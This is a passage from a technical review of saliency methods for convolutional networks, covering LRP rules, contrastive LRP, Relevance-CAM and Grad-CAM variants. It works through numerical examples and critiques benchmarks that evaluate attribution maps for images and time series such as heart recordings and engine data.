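LRP needs no interpolation because it repeats this division at every layer down to the input. A convolutional cell passes its relevance to the positions under its filter. A max-pooling cell passes all its relevance to the largest value in its window, and an average-pooling cell spreads its relevance over the window. In the four-block heart network, a cell in the last convolutional layer can divide its relevance among the 574 samples in its receptive field. If the input has twelve leads, LRP gives each lead its own values, which Grad-CAM cannot do when the filters merge the leads.

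The earlier example of a rising signal shows how the rules act on neighbouring samples. Its one filter subtracts each value from the next, and the class score is 3.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| Basic rule | −2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | −1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Positive-only rule | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The positive-only rule gives the size of each rise at its upper end. The basic rule gives the signal's levels at the two ends of the whole rise, so its map depends on where zero lies on the signal's scale. Adding 10 to every sample changes the basic map to [−12, 0, 15, 0] but doesn't change the score or the positive-only map. As with guided backpropagation, the negative value marks the low side of a supporting rise and is not negative evidence.

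The basic row equals the gradient multiplied by the signal, and this is true in general for networks made of linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling. Suppose that the relevance of each neuron in one layer is its output times its gradient, $R_j = x_j\,\partial y^c/\partial x_j$. For an active ReLU, $x_j = z_j$, so the denominator of the basic rule cancels:

$$R_i = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, z_j\, \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x_j} = x_i \sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{ij}\, \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x_j} = x_i\, \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x_i}.$$

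The same relation then holds at each earlier layer, down to the input. In such a network, the basic rule gives the same position-wise products as HiResCAM, continues them past the convolutional layers, and has the same limitations.

Maps made with the basic rule tend to be noisy for the same reason as gradient maps. The usual remedy is the epsilon rule, or giving positive contributions more weight than the gradient would. Favoring positive contributions usually produces cleaner maps but can make them almost independent of the class.

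### Why positive-only maps barely depend on the class

In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), Gu, Yang and Tresp applied LRP to AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They used the positive-only rule in every layer except the first, where they used a related rule for inputs with a known range. For each image, they computed one map for each of the three most likely classes and one map for ten classes chosen at random from the top hundred. The four maps were almost identical.

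Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, explained this with matrix multiplication. The positive-only rule acts on a layer's relevance like a matrix with no negative entries, and the backward pass multiplies these matrices together. They proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The choice of class sets the starting vector, so after enough layers the class can change only the map's scale, and rescaling the map for display removes that difference.

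A case with two neurons per layer shows how quickly this can happen. Let each layer pass relevance back by

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

One class starts with all its relevance on the first neuron, [1, 0], and another with all its relevance on the second, [0, 1]. After one layer, their relevance vectors are [0.7, 0.3] and [0.4, 0.6]. After three layers, they are [0.583, 0.417] and [0.556, 0.444], and after ten, both round to [0.571, 0.429]. Each layer reduces the difference between the classes to 30% of its previous size.

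Negative entries can prevent this. If the matrix has 1.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere, each column still adds up to 1, so it conserves relevance, but the difference between the two classes doubles at each layer. Small disturbances grow in the same way, so rules that preserve information about the class can also produce noisy maps.

Convolutional layers mix relevance mostly between nearby positions. Relevance at one end of a long recording cannot reach the other end through a few short filters, so a map can still partly show where the evidence for a class lies even when it no longer shows which features provided it. Dense layers connect every position, so they mix relevance faster.

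Sixt and colleagues tested the theory on VGG-16, a ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, using 200 images. In one test, they compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random class. The two maps had a structural similarity very close to 1 for the affected methods, including positive-only LRP, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In another test, they replaced the relevance in a late layer with two random vectors, ran the backward pass for each, and measured the cosine similarity between the results. It rose to at least 0.99 for every modified backward rule they tested except the basic rule and DeepLIFT. With positive-only LRP, the median exceeded 0.999999 even on the six-layer network.

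The angle test matters because structural similarity favours noisy maps, as Binder and colleagues showed. The test also shows that including some negative relevance does not always prevent convergence. Maps with alpha 2 and beta 1, a common choice, still converged, and maps with alpha 5 and beta 4 also converged to a considerable extent on the ResNet-50. Large enough values of alpha and beta prevented convergence but made the maps rather noisy.

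DeepLIFT further supports the explanation. It divides the difference between the scores for an input and a reference input among the input features, and it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other during the backward pass. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT's maps converged too. Gradient maps did not converge in their tests, although gradients depend on the pattern of active ReLUs and max-pooling choices. This result counts against the explanation by Gu and colleagues, who had blamed that pattern, which is the same for every class.

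Sixt and colleagues also confirmed a bug in the code Adebayo and colleagues used for the randomisation tests described earlier. The bug had kept guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when early layers were randomised. In the corrected results, guided maps were still insensitive to randomisation of the last layers.

Positive-only maps can still be useful despite this failure. Sixt and colleagues think local features may have been enough in a study that used these maps on brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, because the disease affects the whole brain and the scans contain little conflicting evidence. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that maps from modified backward rules represent the input information used in a decision and should not be read as scores of the inputs. If so, a map can show that a network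 processes a suspicious watermark, but not which class the watermark supported.

### Contrastive LRP

Gu and colleagues proposed subtracting what the classes have in common. Their contrastive LRP computes one map $R$ for the chosen class and another map $R_{\text{dual}}$ for its opposite, then keeps the positive part of the difference:

$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max(0,\, R - R_{\text{dual}}).$$

In one version, the opposite is all the other classes. If there are $N$ classes and the chosen one has score $y^c$, the backward pass starts with $y^c$ for that class and $-y^c/(N-1)$ for each of the others. These values add up to zero, so relevance cancels at an edge that gets the same amount from every class. In the other version, the opposite is the chosen class with the signs of its last-layer weights reversed.

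The final step in making a contrastive map removes negative values, as Grad-CAM's ReLU does. The difference before that step would show which parts of the input favour the alternatives. The finished map is more specific to the class but shows no negative evidence.

Giving every other class the same share can also remove real evidence. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) describes a small network in which the penalties from two other classes reduce a hidden neuron's relevance to zero, so the map highlights the wrong input.

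Sixt and colleagues object that subtraction does not stop the convergence. In the two-neuron example, the difference between the classes after three layers is [0.027, −0.027]. Keeping only the positive part and rescaling it gives [1, 0], which looks decisive although the two original maps were nearly the same. The remaining difference still depends on the class, but it has lost detail by passing through the same layers.

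### Different rules at different depths

Many practitioners use a sign-preserving rule near the output and a smoother one near the input. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* explains classifiers for microscope images of tissue. It uses the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 1$ in the dense classification layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. Its heatmaps run from −1 to 1 and show evidence for a class in red and evidence against it in blue.

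The earlier atrial fibrillation example, in which a P-wave filter lowers the score of a normal recording by 10, shows why the choice of rule at the last layer matters so much. Under the positive-only rule, the filter gets no relevance, so the inhibition disappears at the first backward step. Under the basic rule, the filter gets a relevance of −10. The layers below can then use a positive-only rule, because it passes on the sign of the relevance it receives. It divides the −10 among the samples that activated the filter, so the P waves appear as negative evidence.

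Combining the rules only partly solves the problem of class-insensitive maps. When Sixt and colleagues tested such a combination on VGG-16, randomising the network's weights changed how bright each region was but largely preserved the fine structure inside it. The relevance from the dense layers could adjust only the coarse pattern. Guided Grad-CAM has the same weakness. The combination also did not prevent global convergence on the ResNet-50.

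The result can also depend on how the network arranges a calculation. Suppose a network adds two inputs, $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, to get a score of 5. The positive-only rule assigns 3 to $a$ and 2 to $b$. A second network first computes $u = 2a - b = 4$ and $v = 2b - a = 1$, then adds $u$ and $v$. It gives the same score as the first network for these inputs and others close to them, but the positive-only rule now assigns 4 to $a$ and 1 to $b$. The basic rule assigns 3 and 2 in both networks because their gradients are the same.

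Applying LRP to real networks requires further choices. Gu and colleagues skipped biases and normalisation layers in the backward pass, and attributed GoogLeNet's blurrier maps to its average-pooling layers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists modified backward rules among the hidden choices that lead to failed sanity checks. Readers cannot interpret the colours in a paper's maps if they know only that it used LRP. The paper should state the rule for each group of layers, the values of $\varepsilon$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and how it handled biases, normalisation and skip connections.

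### Relevance-CAM

Relevance-CAM uses LRP only to weight the feature maps. It carries relevance back to a chosen convolutional layer, adds it up over all positions in each feature map, and uses the total as the channel weight:

$$\alpha^c_k = \sum_{i,j} R^{c,k}_{ij}, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

Lee combines the positive-only rule with the starting values of contrastive LRP to make the weights more sensitive to the class. The map has the resolution of the chosen layer and needs interpolation, so the gain in detail comes from being able to use earlier layers.

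Grad-CAM gave a blank map for the rising signal. If the signal is the only feature map in its layer, its total relevance under any conserving rule is the class score, 3. Without the contrastive step, Relevance-CAM would therefore return [6, 9, 15, 6]. This map is not blank, but it highlights all four steps, including the last, which contributed nothing, because Relevance-CAM still gives each feature map a single weight.

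Lee tested the method on 2,000 random ImageNet validation images, keeping only those the network classified correctly. ResNet-50 has four groups of convolutional layers, and the grid step doubles from each group to the next. For the average drop, the network received only the half of the pixels with the highest values. The overlap is the intersection over union with the annotated box.

| Method | Average drop, group 2 | Average drop, group 4 | Overlap, group 1 | Overlap, group 2 | Overlap, group 4 |
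|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 74.91% | 23.13% | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 71.15% | 22.03% | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Score-CAM | 56.59% | 21.89% | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Relevance-CAM | 39.02% | 21.53% | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

The four methods perform almost equally at the last group of layers. At the second group, Relevance-CAM's average drop in confidence is about half of Grad-CAM's, and keeping only the pixels it highlights increased confidence on 16.6% of images, compared with 4.45% for Grad-CAM. Relevance-CAM needs one forward and one backward pass. According to Lee, Score-CAM usually takes more than 500 times as long.

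These results show that relevance is a much better channel weight than the averaged gradient at early layers. They do not show that an early map explains the network better than the usual late one, because Relevance-CAM's own average drop, where lower is better, was 39.02% at the second group and 21.53% at the last. Keeping half the pixels is also a poor test of fine detail, since a map that locates the object only roughly can pass it.

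The benefit depends on the network. On VGG-16, Relevance-CAM's average drop was 22.42% after the last pooling layer but 72.25% after the third, where Grad-CAM's was 85.43%. Lee concludes that the intermediate layers of VGG-16 are worse at extracting class-specific features than those of ResNet-50.

Lee attributes Grad-CAM's poor maps at early layers to shattered gradients, which become noisy and discontinuous in deep networks. Positive and negative gradients cancelling in the average could also explain them. A useful control would multiply each gradient by its activation before summing over positions, which gives the total relevance under the basic rule. If those weights worked as well as Lee's, the averaging would be the main problem, and the positive-only rule would be unnecessary.

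The paper also claims that even the first group of ResNet-50 extracts class-specific features. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, Relevance-CAM separated the two animals at that depth. Lee argues that relevance from deeper layers can't explain the separation, because it only sets one weight per feature map and can't move a highlight from one animal to the other. Some early feature map must therefore respond more to one animal than to the other.

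That reply is correct for the photograph, but the feature map may respond to stripes, which would separate a zebra from an elephant without being specific to zebras. Another of Lee's examples also suggests that the maps can respond to features that aren't specific to one class. For a magpie on a rod, the maps from the last two groups marked only the bird, while those from the first group marked the rod as clearly as the bird. Lee suggests that the early layers treat the bird and its usual perch as one class. A simpler explanation is that the same edge filters respond to both.

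### Signed relevance in time series

LRP suits signals because it returns a signed relevance value for every sample of every channel. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* applies it to recordings of people walking, where the relevance values of all inputs add up to the score for a given person. An analyst can sum these values over a phase of the step or over one channel to compare moments and body parts.

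*Explainable Deep Learning for Medical Time Series Data* (Frick, Glüge and colleagues, 2021) compared the epsilon rule with Grad-CAM and other methods on artificial signals. Each dataset had two classes of 1,000 signals, which differed in the shape or position of a square wave. Some versions added noise or a constant background. The network had three blocks, each with two convolutions and a max-pooling layer, and then one dense layer. It reached perfect test accuracy. Because the relevant time steps were known in advance, the study could score each map by how much of it fell inside them and how much of them it missed.

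LRP scored below Grad-CAM on both measures, and its maps were noisier, although interpolation blurred Grad-CAM's maps across the edges of the square wave. Frick and colleagues used an $\varepsilon$ of only 10⁻⁷, which makes the rule almost identical to the basic LRP rule, and LRP's results were close to those for gradient times input. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how LRP would perform with the alpha-beta rule or with different rules at different depths.

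The measures were also unsuited to negative evidence. The first divides each value by the sum of the whole map, so its results are hard to interpret when positive and negative values cancel. For the signed map [0, 6, −1, −4], the sum is 1, so step 2 would account for 600% of the explanation. The second counts any value below a small positive threshold as missing, so negative values that correctly mark inhibition inside the relevant stretch would count as errors.

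In one dataset, the relevant stretch dropped from the background level to zero, and both LRP and Grad-CAM failed. LRP multiplies by the input, so a sample with the value zero gets no relevance under the epsilon rule. Frick and colleagues explain Grad-CAM's failure similarly, saying that an input of zeros can produce feature maps of zeros.

For LRP, the choice of zero depends partly on how the data are prepared. Subtracting the background from every sample would make the dip's values negative, and adjusting the first layer's biases would keep the network's outputs the same. The dip could then receive relevance. Similarly, removing the average voltage from a heart recording before training can determine whether a flat stretch appears in the map.

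Neither Frick and colleagues' scores nor a blue patch on a recording can establish that LRP found inhibition that Grad-CAM missed. Even consistent negative values can be puzzling. In Bach and colleagues' tests of an older type of image classifier, the tails of aeroplanes regularly received negative relevance for the class "aeroplane". Masking the tails and checking whether the "aeroplane" score rises would show whether they counted against the class.

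The same test works for signals. In the atrial fibrillation example, a researcher could replace each P wave with a smooth line between its ends, then compare the change in the class score with the relevance that LRP gave those samples. If the score rises by about 10, the relevance of −10 is right in both sign and size. The researcher could also replace equally long stretches elsewhere in the heartbeat to check whether the rise is a side effect of editing the recording.

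A fair comparison also needs Grad-CAM's signed map, taken before the ReLU. In a network with global average pooling, that map would already mark the P waves as negative, at the resolution of its grid. Comparing LRP only with the heatmap after the ReLU would make this negative evidence look like something only LRP can find, when the ReLU had simply removed it from Grad-CAM's map. LRP's remaining advantages would be finer timing and separate values for each lead, which the researcher could test by flattening the P wave in one lead at a time.

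## What comparative tests show

Researchers have ranked Grad-CAM and its proposed remedies in many experiments, and the rankings often conflict, partly because the tests measure different things. Nearly all of the tests also don't account for evidence against the class, so they can't distinguish a method that shows it from one that leaves it out.

### What each kind of test can settle

A localisation test can show whether a map highlights what a person marked, but not whether the network used it. Comparing the map with annotations helps explain the network's behaviour only once other evidence has shown that the map is faithful. In *Don't Get Me Wrong*, a benchmark of explanation methods for time series, Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) recommend checking faithfulness first. If a faithful map then highlights data outside the labelled stretch of a recording, the network may be relying on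 a shortcut, or the label may be wrong.

A perturbation test needs no annotations and directly checks whether the output depends on the highlighted values. But the result also depends on what replaces those values, since a stretch of zeros may be unlike anything in the training data. The test can also miss redundant evidence. If the class score is the larger of two features and both equal 5, removing either one leaves the score at 5, so both appear unimportant.

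Retraining avoids testing a network on inputs unlike those it was trained on. *TimeSliver* (2026), which proposes an explainable classifier for time series, ranks time points by their positive attribution, retrains networks on only the highest-ranked points and averages the accuracy over four architectures. High accuracy shows that those points carry information about the class, but not that the original network used them, because the retrained networks may find other patterns there.

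With synthetic data, researchers know where the relevant input is. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) describes a software package that adds a short class-specific feature to a background signal and records its position. The package then computes standard scores, such as the share of a map's relevance that lies inside the feature. Researchers can therefore measure timing errors, though a network may use only part of the added feature, such as its edges.

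Perturbation scores can also differ between classes. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) investigates this by scoring the same attributions by perturbation and against planted features. One possible cause appears in a network that separates faulty signals from normal ones. Flattening the fault makes a faulty signal normal, so a correct map scores well. A normal signal has no fault to flatten and may stay normal whatever the test removes, in which case even a correct map scores near zero.

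### Why negative evidence earns no credit

Annotations usually mark positions as relevant or irrelevant, with no label for inhibition. Average drop measures how much confidence falls when only the highlighted part of the input is kept, and it counts any rise as zero. Deletion tests start with the inputs that have the highest saliency values and often stop early. Löffler and colleagues replaced only 20% of the inputs, so those with the most negative values in a signed map would normally stay in place.

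A related measure counts how often the network's confidence increases when it receives only the highlighted part of the image. Removing regions that lower the class score can cause such an increase, so a map can score better by leaving them unhighlighted. But the score is the same whether the map marks those regions as negative or as irrelevant.

The removal score in ARCC could be a better test of negative evidence. It comes from a test called ROAD (Remove and Debias), which also removes the least important pixels first. In the earlier four-step example, the signed map [0, 6, −1, −4] ranks step 4 lowest, and removing that step raises the class score from 1 to 5. After the ReLU, steps 1, 3 and 4 are tied, so the map no longer determines which to remove first. Domeniconi and colleagues define CAM maps with the ReLU already applied, so the ranking of negative values is lost before the test begins.

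The compactness part of ARCC can penalise a signed map. Rescaling the four-step map so that its minimum becomes zero gives [0.4, 1, 0.3, 0], which averages 0.43. The heatmap after the ReLU, [0, 1, 0, 0], averages 0.25, so it counts as more compact.

### A test for negative evidence

A region that counts against the class should raise the class score when it is gone. Write $x_{\setminus S}$ for the input $x$ after removing region $S$. The change in the score, and the change that a signed map predicts, are

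$$G(S) = y^c(x_{\setminus S}) - y^c(x), \qquad G(S) \approx -\sum_{i \in S} M^c_i.$$

For the four-step example, removing the features at one step at a time gives these results.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual change in the class score | 0 | −6 | +1 | +4 |
| Change predicted by the signed map | 0 | −6 | +1 | +4 |
| Change predicted by the heatmap | 0 | −6 | 0 | 0 |

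In a real network, the researcher would remove the most negative region and compare the change in the class score with the change from removing equally large regions where the map is near zero. Repeating the test with several replacement values would show whether the result depends on the value chosen. The map must keep its original scale, and the test should use the class score rather than the probability because a probability near 1 has almost no room to rise.

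A map without negative values can't show which region to remove to raise the score. In the example, removing a random one of the three steps where the heatmap is zero would raise the score by 1.7 on average, whereas removing the step with the most negative value in the signed map would raise it by 4.

Synthetic signals could also make the location of the inhibition known. Each waveform would contain two kinds of pulse, A and B, with random heights and times, and would belong to the class "yes" if pulse A is taller. An accurate network has to treat pulse B as evidence against "yes". The network should have a single output for "yes", because a network with two class scores could use pulse B to raise the score for "no" without lowering the score for "yes".

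### Checking the metrics against a known answer

Domeniconi and colleagues tested the metrics before using them to evaluate RefineCAM. They made three maps that explain nothing and scored them on 1,000 ImageNet images. One had random values, one was 1 everywhere except for a single pixel, and one was 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. The last map fooled both average drop and ADCC, an older composite metric. ADCC has the same form as ARCC but uses the average drop $D$ in place of the removal score:

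$$\text{ADCC} = 3\Big(\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{1 - X} + \frac{1}{1 - D}\Big)^{-1}.$$

The map highlights half the image, so $X$ is 0.5, and if it always uses the same two special pixels, its self-consistency $C$ is 1. Multiplying the image by the map only darkens the image. If this lowers the network's confidence by 10%, ADCC is 0.73, close to the scores of real methods. But the map ranks almost no pixel above any other, so its removal score is near zero. If that score is 0.02, ARCC is 0.06.

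To check the metrics against a known answer, Domeniconi and colleagues placed circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shapes had random colours, sizes, positions and rotations. All six classes used the same distribution of backgrounds, and the test backgrounds were new, so the background carried no information about the class. The four networks reached about 99% test accuracy.

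They then ran ten explanation methods and measured the cosine similarity between each map and the true position of the figure. A good metric should rise and fall with this similarity. ARCC followed it most closely, and average drop followed it least. They repeated the check on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds where the reference score comes from removing body parts. ARCC and ROAD did about equally well, and average drop again came last.

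The case against average drop is therefore strong, which weakens many of the published claims for Grad-CAM variants, including those for Grad-CAM++, Fusion-CAM and ADAPT-CAM. The case for preferring ARCC to ROAD is weaker, because cosine similarity, like ARCC but unlike ROAD, depends on how compact a map is. If a figure fills 4% of the image, a uniform map has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with it, and dimming the map's background raises that value even if the ranking of the pixels stays the same. ARCC's lead on the shapes may partly reflect this shared dependence on compactness.

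The known answer is also not fully certain, because a network might recognise a square from its corners, and a faithful map of the corners would then match the whole square poorly. The ten methods did not include plain Grad-CAM or LRP, and all the CAM maps came from the shallowest stage of each network, so the check provides little evidence about the usual maps from the last layer.

DeepLIFT, one of the ten methods, resembles LRP. In the ImageNet test, its ARCC score on VGG11 was 0.54, higher than that of any CAM method with or without RefineCAM. It scored only 0.14 on ConvNeXt-Tiny and 0.07 on Swin-Tiny, so a method that passes relevance back to the input can rank first or near the bottom depending on the network.

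### Twelve networks and two late layers

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* contains the largest comparison of CAM variants. Cai tested them on the full ImageNet validation set with eight convolutional networks and four sizes of Swin Transformer. The six metrics were average drop, increase in confidence, loss of confidence after masking the highlighted part, self-consistency, compactness and ADCC. As a baseline, Cai gave the feature maps random weights between −1 and 1.

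The comparison applied each method to two target layers, the one just before global average pooling and the last convolutional layer. In a ResNet, both have a 7 × 7 grid, and a normalisation layer, the addition of the skip connection and a ReLU separate them. The comparison therefore shows the effect of selecting feature maps that can still contain negative values, but not of using a finer grid. The ResNet-50 results below give the layer before pooling first in each pair.

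| Method | Average drop | ADCC |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 13.84% → 16.91% | 78.64 → 78.53 |
| HiResCAM | 13.84% → 18.00% | 78.64 → 78.74 |
| XGradCAM | 13.84% → 40.03% | 78.64 → 66.56 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 14.27% → 21.52% | 77.20 → 78.43 |
| Random weights | 67.35% → 67.85% | 48.77 → 47.92 |

Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGradCAM give the same map when computed before pooling. When computed at the convolution itself, their maps differ, and all three preserve less of the network's confidence. The drop is largest for XGradCAM, probably because it divides each feature map's contribution by the map's average, which can be close to zero when positive and negative values cancel.

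Grad-CAM++ also preserved less confidence at the convolution, but its ADCC score improved because its maps became more compact. Choosing the layer by ADCC would therefore give a different result from choosing it by average drop.

The choice of layer mattered even more in some other networks. With VGG-16, the average drop for Grad-CAM++ rose from 22.44% to 67.26% at the last convolutional layer. In the Swin Transformers, Cai compared the layer before pooling with the first normalisation layer of the last block. Grad-CAM and most of the other methods clearly beat random weights at the layer before pooling, but at the normalisation layer, less than one block earlier, they did no better than random weights on ADCC, increase in confidence and masking.

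VGG-16 also allows a comparison of averaged and position-wise gradients, because it has no global average pooling. Grad-CAM did better than HiResCAM on average drop (22.67% against 25.07%) and on masking, where hiding the highlighted regions removed 38.68% of the confidence against 35.66%. These results are weak evidence against the argument that averaging makes maps less faithful. Grad-CAM's maps also highlighted more of the image, which helps on both measures, and HiResCAM's guarantee does not cover VGG-16, because it has three dense layers. A fair test would show the network the same number of pixels from each map.

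ShapleyCAM, Cai's own method, adds second derivatives to the weights. Before pooling, it had the best ADCC score on seven of the eight convolutional networks, but its lead over Grad-CAM was small (for example, 78.77 against 78.64 on ResNet-50). With 50,000 images, this difference may well be reproducible, but it is hard to treat as a gain in faithfulness because a nearly uniform map can also get a high ADCC score.

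### Nine methods on time series

Löffler and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM, LRP and four other methods. They trained fully convolutional networks (FCNs) and temporal convolutional networks (TCNs) on six public datasets that included engine noise, gestures and pedestrian counts.

Five criteria applied to these classifiers. The faithfulness test replaced the highest-ranked values with the dataset's mean and tracked the class probability. The sanity score measured how much the map changed after randomising the weights, and class sensitivity compared the maps for the most and least likely classes. Robustness measured how much slight noise changed the map, and stability measured how similar the maps were within a class. A sixth criterion, localisation, applied only to networks that label every time step.

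The table gives the main results for the relevant methods. A dash means that Löffler and colleagues did not single out the method on that criterion.

| Method | Faithfulness | Sanity | Class sensitivity | Robustness | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Among the best | – | Highest | Fairly high | Highest |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Among the best | Low | – | Fairly high | Lower |
| Guided backpropagation | Average | Low | Low | – | Lower |
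| LRP | Average | Low | – | Fairly high | Lower |
| Plain gradient | Average | High | – | Lower | Lower |

No method did well on every criterion, and scores depended strongly on the dataset. Grad-CAM did well on faithfulness when the test replaced individual values, but both it and Guided Grad-CAM scored comparatively low when the test replaced a connected stretch around the most relevant point. Löffler and colleagues suspect that the important features in many of the datasets don't form a single stretch.

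The FCN's global max pooling may have improved Grad-CAM's results. This pooling uses only the strongest occurrence of a feature, but Grad-CAM also highlights weaker ones. If the test erases the strongest occurrence, the pooling uses the next strongest instead. When the test erases several values in succession, a highlight that was wrong for the original input therefore counts in Grad-CAM's favor.

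This benchmark hardly tests the coarse grid, because the FCN moves its filters one sample at a time and their widths of 7, 5, 3 and 3 give a receptive field of only 15 samples. But the FCN uses no padding, so its last layer has 14 fewer cells than the input has samples. A series of 24 samples leaves only 10 cells, centred on samples 8 to 17. Stretching them over the whole series would move the outermost highlights by 7 samples.

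The low sanity score for LRP applies to only one rule, which uses an $\varepsilon$ of 10⁻⁹ and is practically the same as the basic rule. The test also measured change by structural similarity, which favours noisy maps. Random maps scored well for sanity. They also scored 0.57 for faithfulness with the TCN on the engine-noise dataset FordB, a score Löffler and colleagues call relatively high. They conclude that the other methods' faithfulness scores need further tests before anyone relies on them.

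Grad-CAM's nearly perfect localisation score was measured on recordings of an electric screwdriver. The score is based on how much of each labelled segment the network's predictions cover, counting only predictions at time steps where the map exceeds a threshold. A map that highlighted the entire recording would not be penalised. Negative values can't exceed the threshold, so they never count. The network, U-Time, also restores the full time resolution before its output, so a map from its last convolutional layer may largely repeat the predicted labels.

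*TimeSliver* tests more directly whether maps locate the relevant time points, using synthetic series. It reports the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if a map ranks every relevant time point above every irrelevant one. Grad-CAM scored 0.64, 0.61, 0.61 and 0.55, so it ranked many irrelevant points too high. A random ranking scores about as much as the share of relevant points, so 0.6 is far better than chance if a tenth of the series is relevant, but only slightly better if half of it is.

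### Predicting when an engine will fail

Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz (2023), in *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)*, compared Grad-CAM with LRP, the plain gradient, LIME and SHAP on a network that predicts the remaining life of an aircraft engine. Each of the 256 test samples had 20 variables and 160 time steps. Grad-CAM had the highest value on five of eight measures, and its best results came from the second layer of a network with 16 convolutional layers.

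Most of the five wins are on measures that barely test faithfulness, so the result is weaker evidence for using an early layer than it looks. Two of the measures test whether identical inputs get identical explanations and whether different inputs get different ones. Grad-CAM and several other methods tied for the top score of 1.000 on both. A third, stability, tests whether similar inputs get similar explanations, and Grad-CAM scored 0.653 against −0.037 for LRP. A method that simply returned the input as the explanation would score 1 on all three without using the network. Maps from the second layer may do well partly because they still resemble the signal.

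The other two wins are on coherence and congruency. Coherence is the difference between the prediction error on the original signal and the error after removing the values the explanation marks as unimportant. This difference should be small for a good explanation, because removing unimportant values should change little. Congruency is the standard deviation of that difference, so a low value seems better here too. If so, Grad-CAM's scores on both measures, which were the highest in the comparison, were the worst.

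The selectivity test is more informative because it removes the most important values first and measures how much the error grows. Grad-CAM scored 0.741, compared with 0.599 for LRP and 0.450 for the plain gradient. Grad-CAM's selectivity fell at deeper layers, which supports the case for a finer grid. Solís-Martín and colleagues suggest that the large blocks in a deep map include many values that don't matter.

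However, the replacement value had a large effect. LIME's selectivity was 0.835 when the perturbation set values to zero and 0.573 when it used the segment mean, a bigger difference than the gap between Grad-CAM and LRP.

The study also gave Grad-CAM more chances to succeed by adding averages of the gradient along single axes to the channel weights, trying different strengths for these terms at every layer, and reporting the best setting. The network's tanh activations can produce negative feature values, which make the signs in a map ambiguous. A fairer comparison would choose the layer and strengths on one set of engines, tune LRP's rules on the same set, and test both methods on other engines.

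### Maps that people checked by eye

Many studies of signals still rely on inspecting the maps. *SignalGrad-CAM*, by Pe, Buonocore and colleagues, applied Grad-CAM and HiResCAM to heart recordings, sounds and body movements. For a recording of jangling keys, the map was brightest near the end, where the keys could be heard jangling. This is a sensible check that the map highlights the right part of the recording, but it is only one example.

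For a thumbs-up gesture, the maps highlighted the fingers, the left knee and the head. Pe and colleagues treat the knee and head as spurious features that the network used. However, Grad-CAM can also highlight channels that the network didn't use, so the map alone cannot establish whether the network used these. Replacing the knee's movement with that from another recording, while leaving the hand unchanged, would show whether the class score depends on the knee's movement.

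Their software also affects comparisons between classes. If a network returns only softmax probabilities, the package uses the logarithm of the probability in place of the class score. The difference between the two depends on all the class scores, although the substitution assumes it is constant. The result is the map for the softmax probability, which Cai analysed, divided by $p^c$. Like that map, it compares the class with the alternatives and fades as the network becomes certain. It may be useful, but it measures something different from ordinary Grad-CAM, and a study that mixes the two could mistake this difference for a difference between networks.

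### The methods against four questions

In the table, "finer" means that a map's values are more closely spaced, because few tests have measured how far a highlight lies from its cause. "No evidence" means no study discussed so far tested the point.

| Method | Finer position | Negative evidence retained | Dependence on the class | Evidence of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM heatmap | No | No | Strong in the time-series benchmark | Mixed: good in some removal tests, but it can highlight disconnected cells |
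| Grad-CAM signed map | No | Yes, as a net value per cell | Yes, but shifts shared by all classes affect it | Exact with global average pooling and one linear layer; no evidence from removing negative cells |
| HiResCAM | No, at the same layer | Only before its final ReLU | Yes, where its guarantee holds | Exact with one linear layer after the feature maps; behind Grad-CAM in removal tests on VGG-16 |
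| Grad-CAM++ | No, at the same layer | No | Weaker: it can highlight objects of other classes | Mixed, and mostly from average drop |
| LayerCAM | Yes, at earlier layers | No | Weaker: it can highlight objects of other classes | No evidence that early maps are more faithful than late ones |
| RefineCAM | Yes | No | No evidence | Better than most shallow maps on convolutional networks; no evidence against the usual last-layer map |
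| Relevance-CAM | Yes, at earlier layers | No evidence | Shown only in example images | Better than Grad-CAM at early layers, but its own late maps did better |
| Guided backpropagation | Yes | No | Weak in ordinary classifiers | Mixed: good in an occlusion test, but it partly redraws the input |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Yes | No | Mostly from the Grad-CAM region | Mixed: little gain over Grad-CAM in tests |
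| LRP, basic or epsilon rule | Yes | Yes, though a negative value may only mark the low side of a rise | Yes | Mixed: behind Grad-CAM in several time-series tests |
| LRP, positive-only rule | Yes | No | Very weak in deep networks | No evidence for this rule alone |
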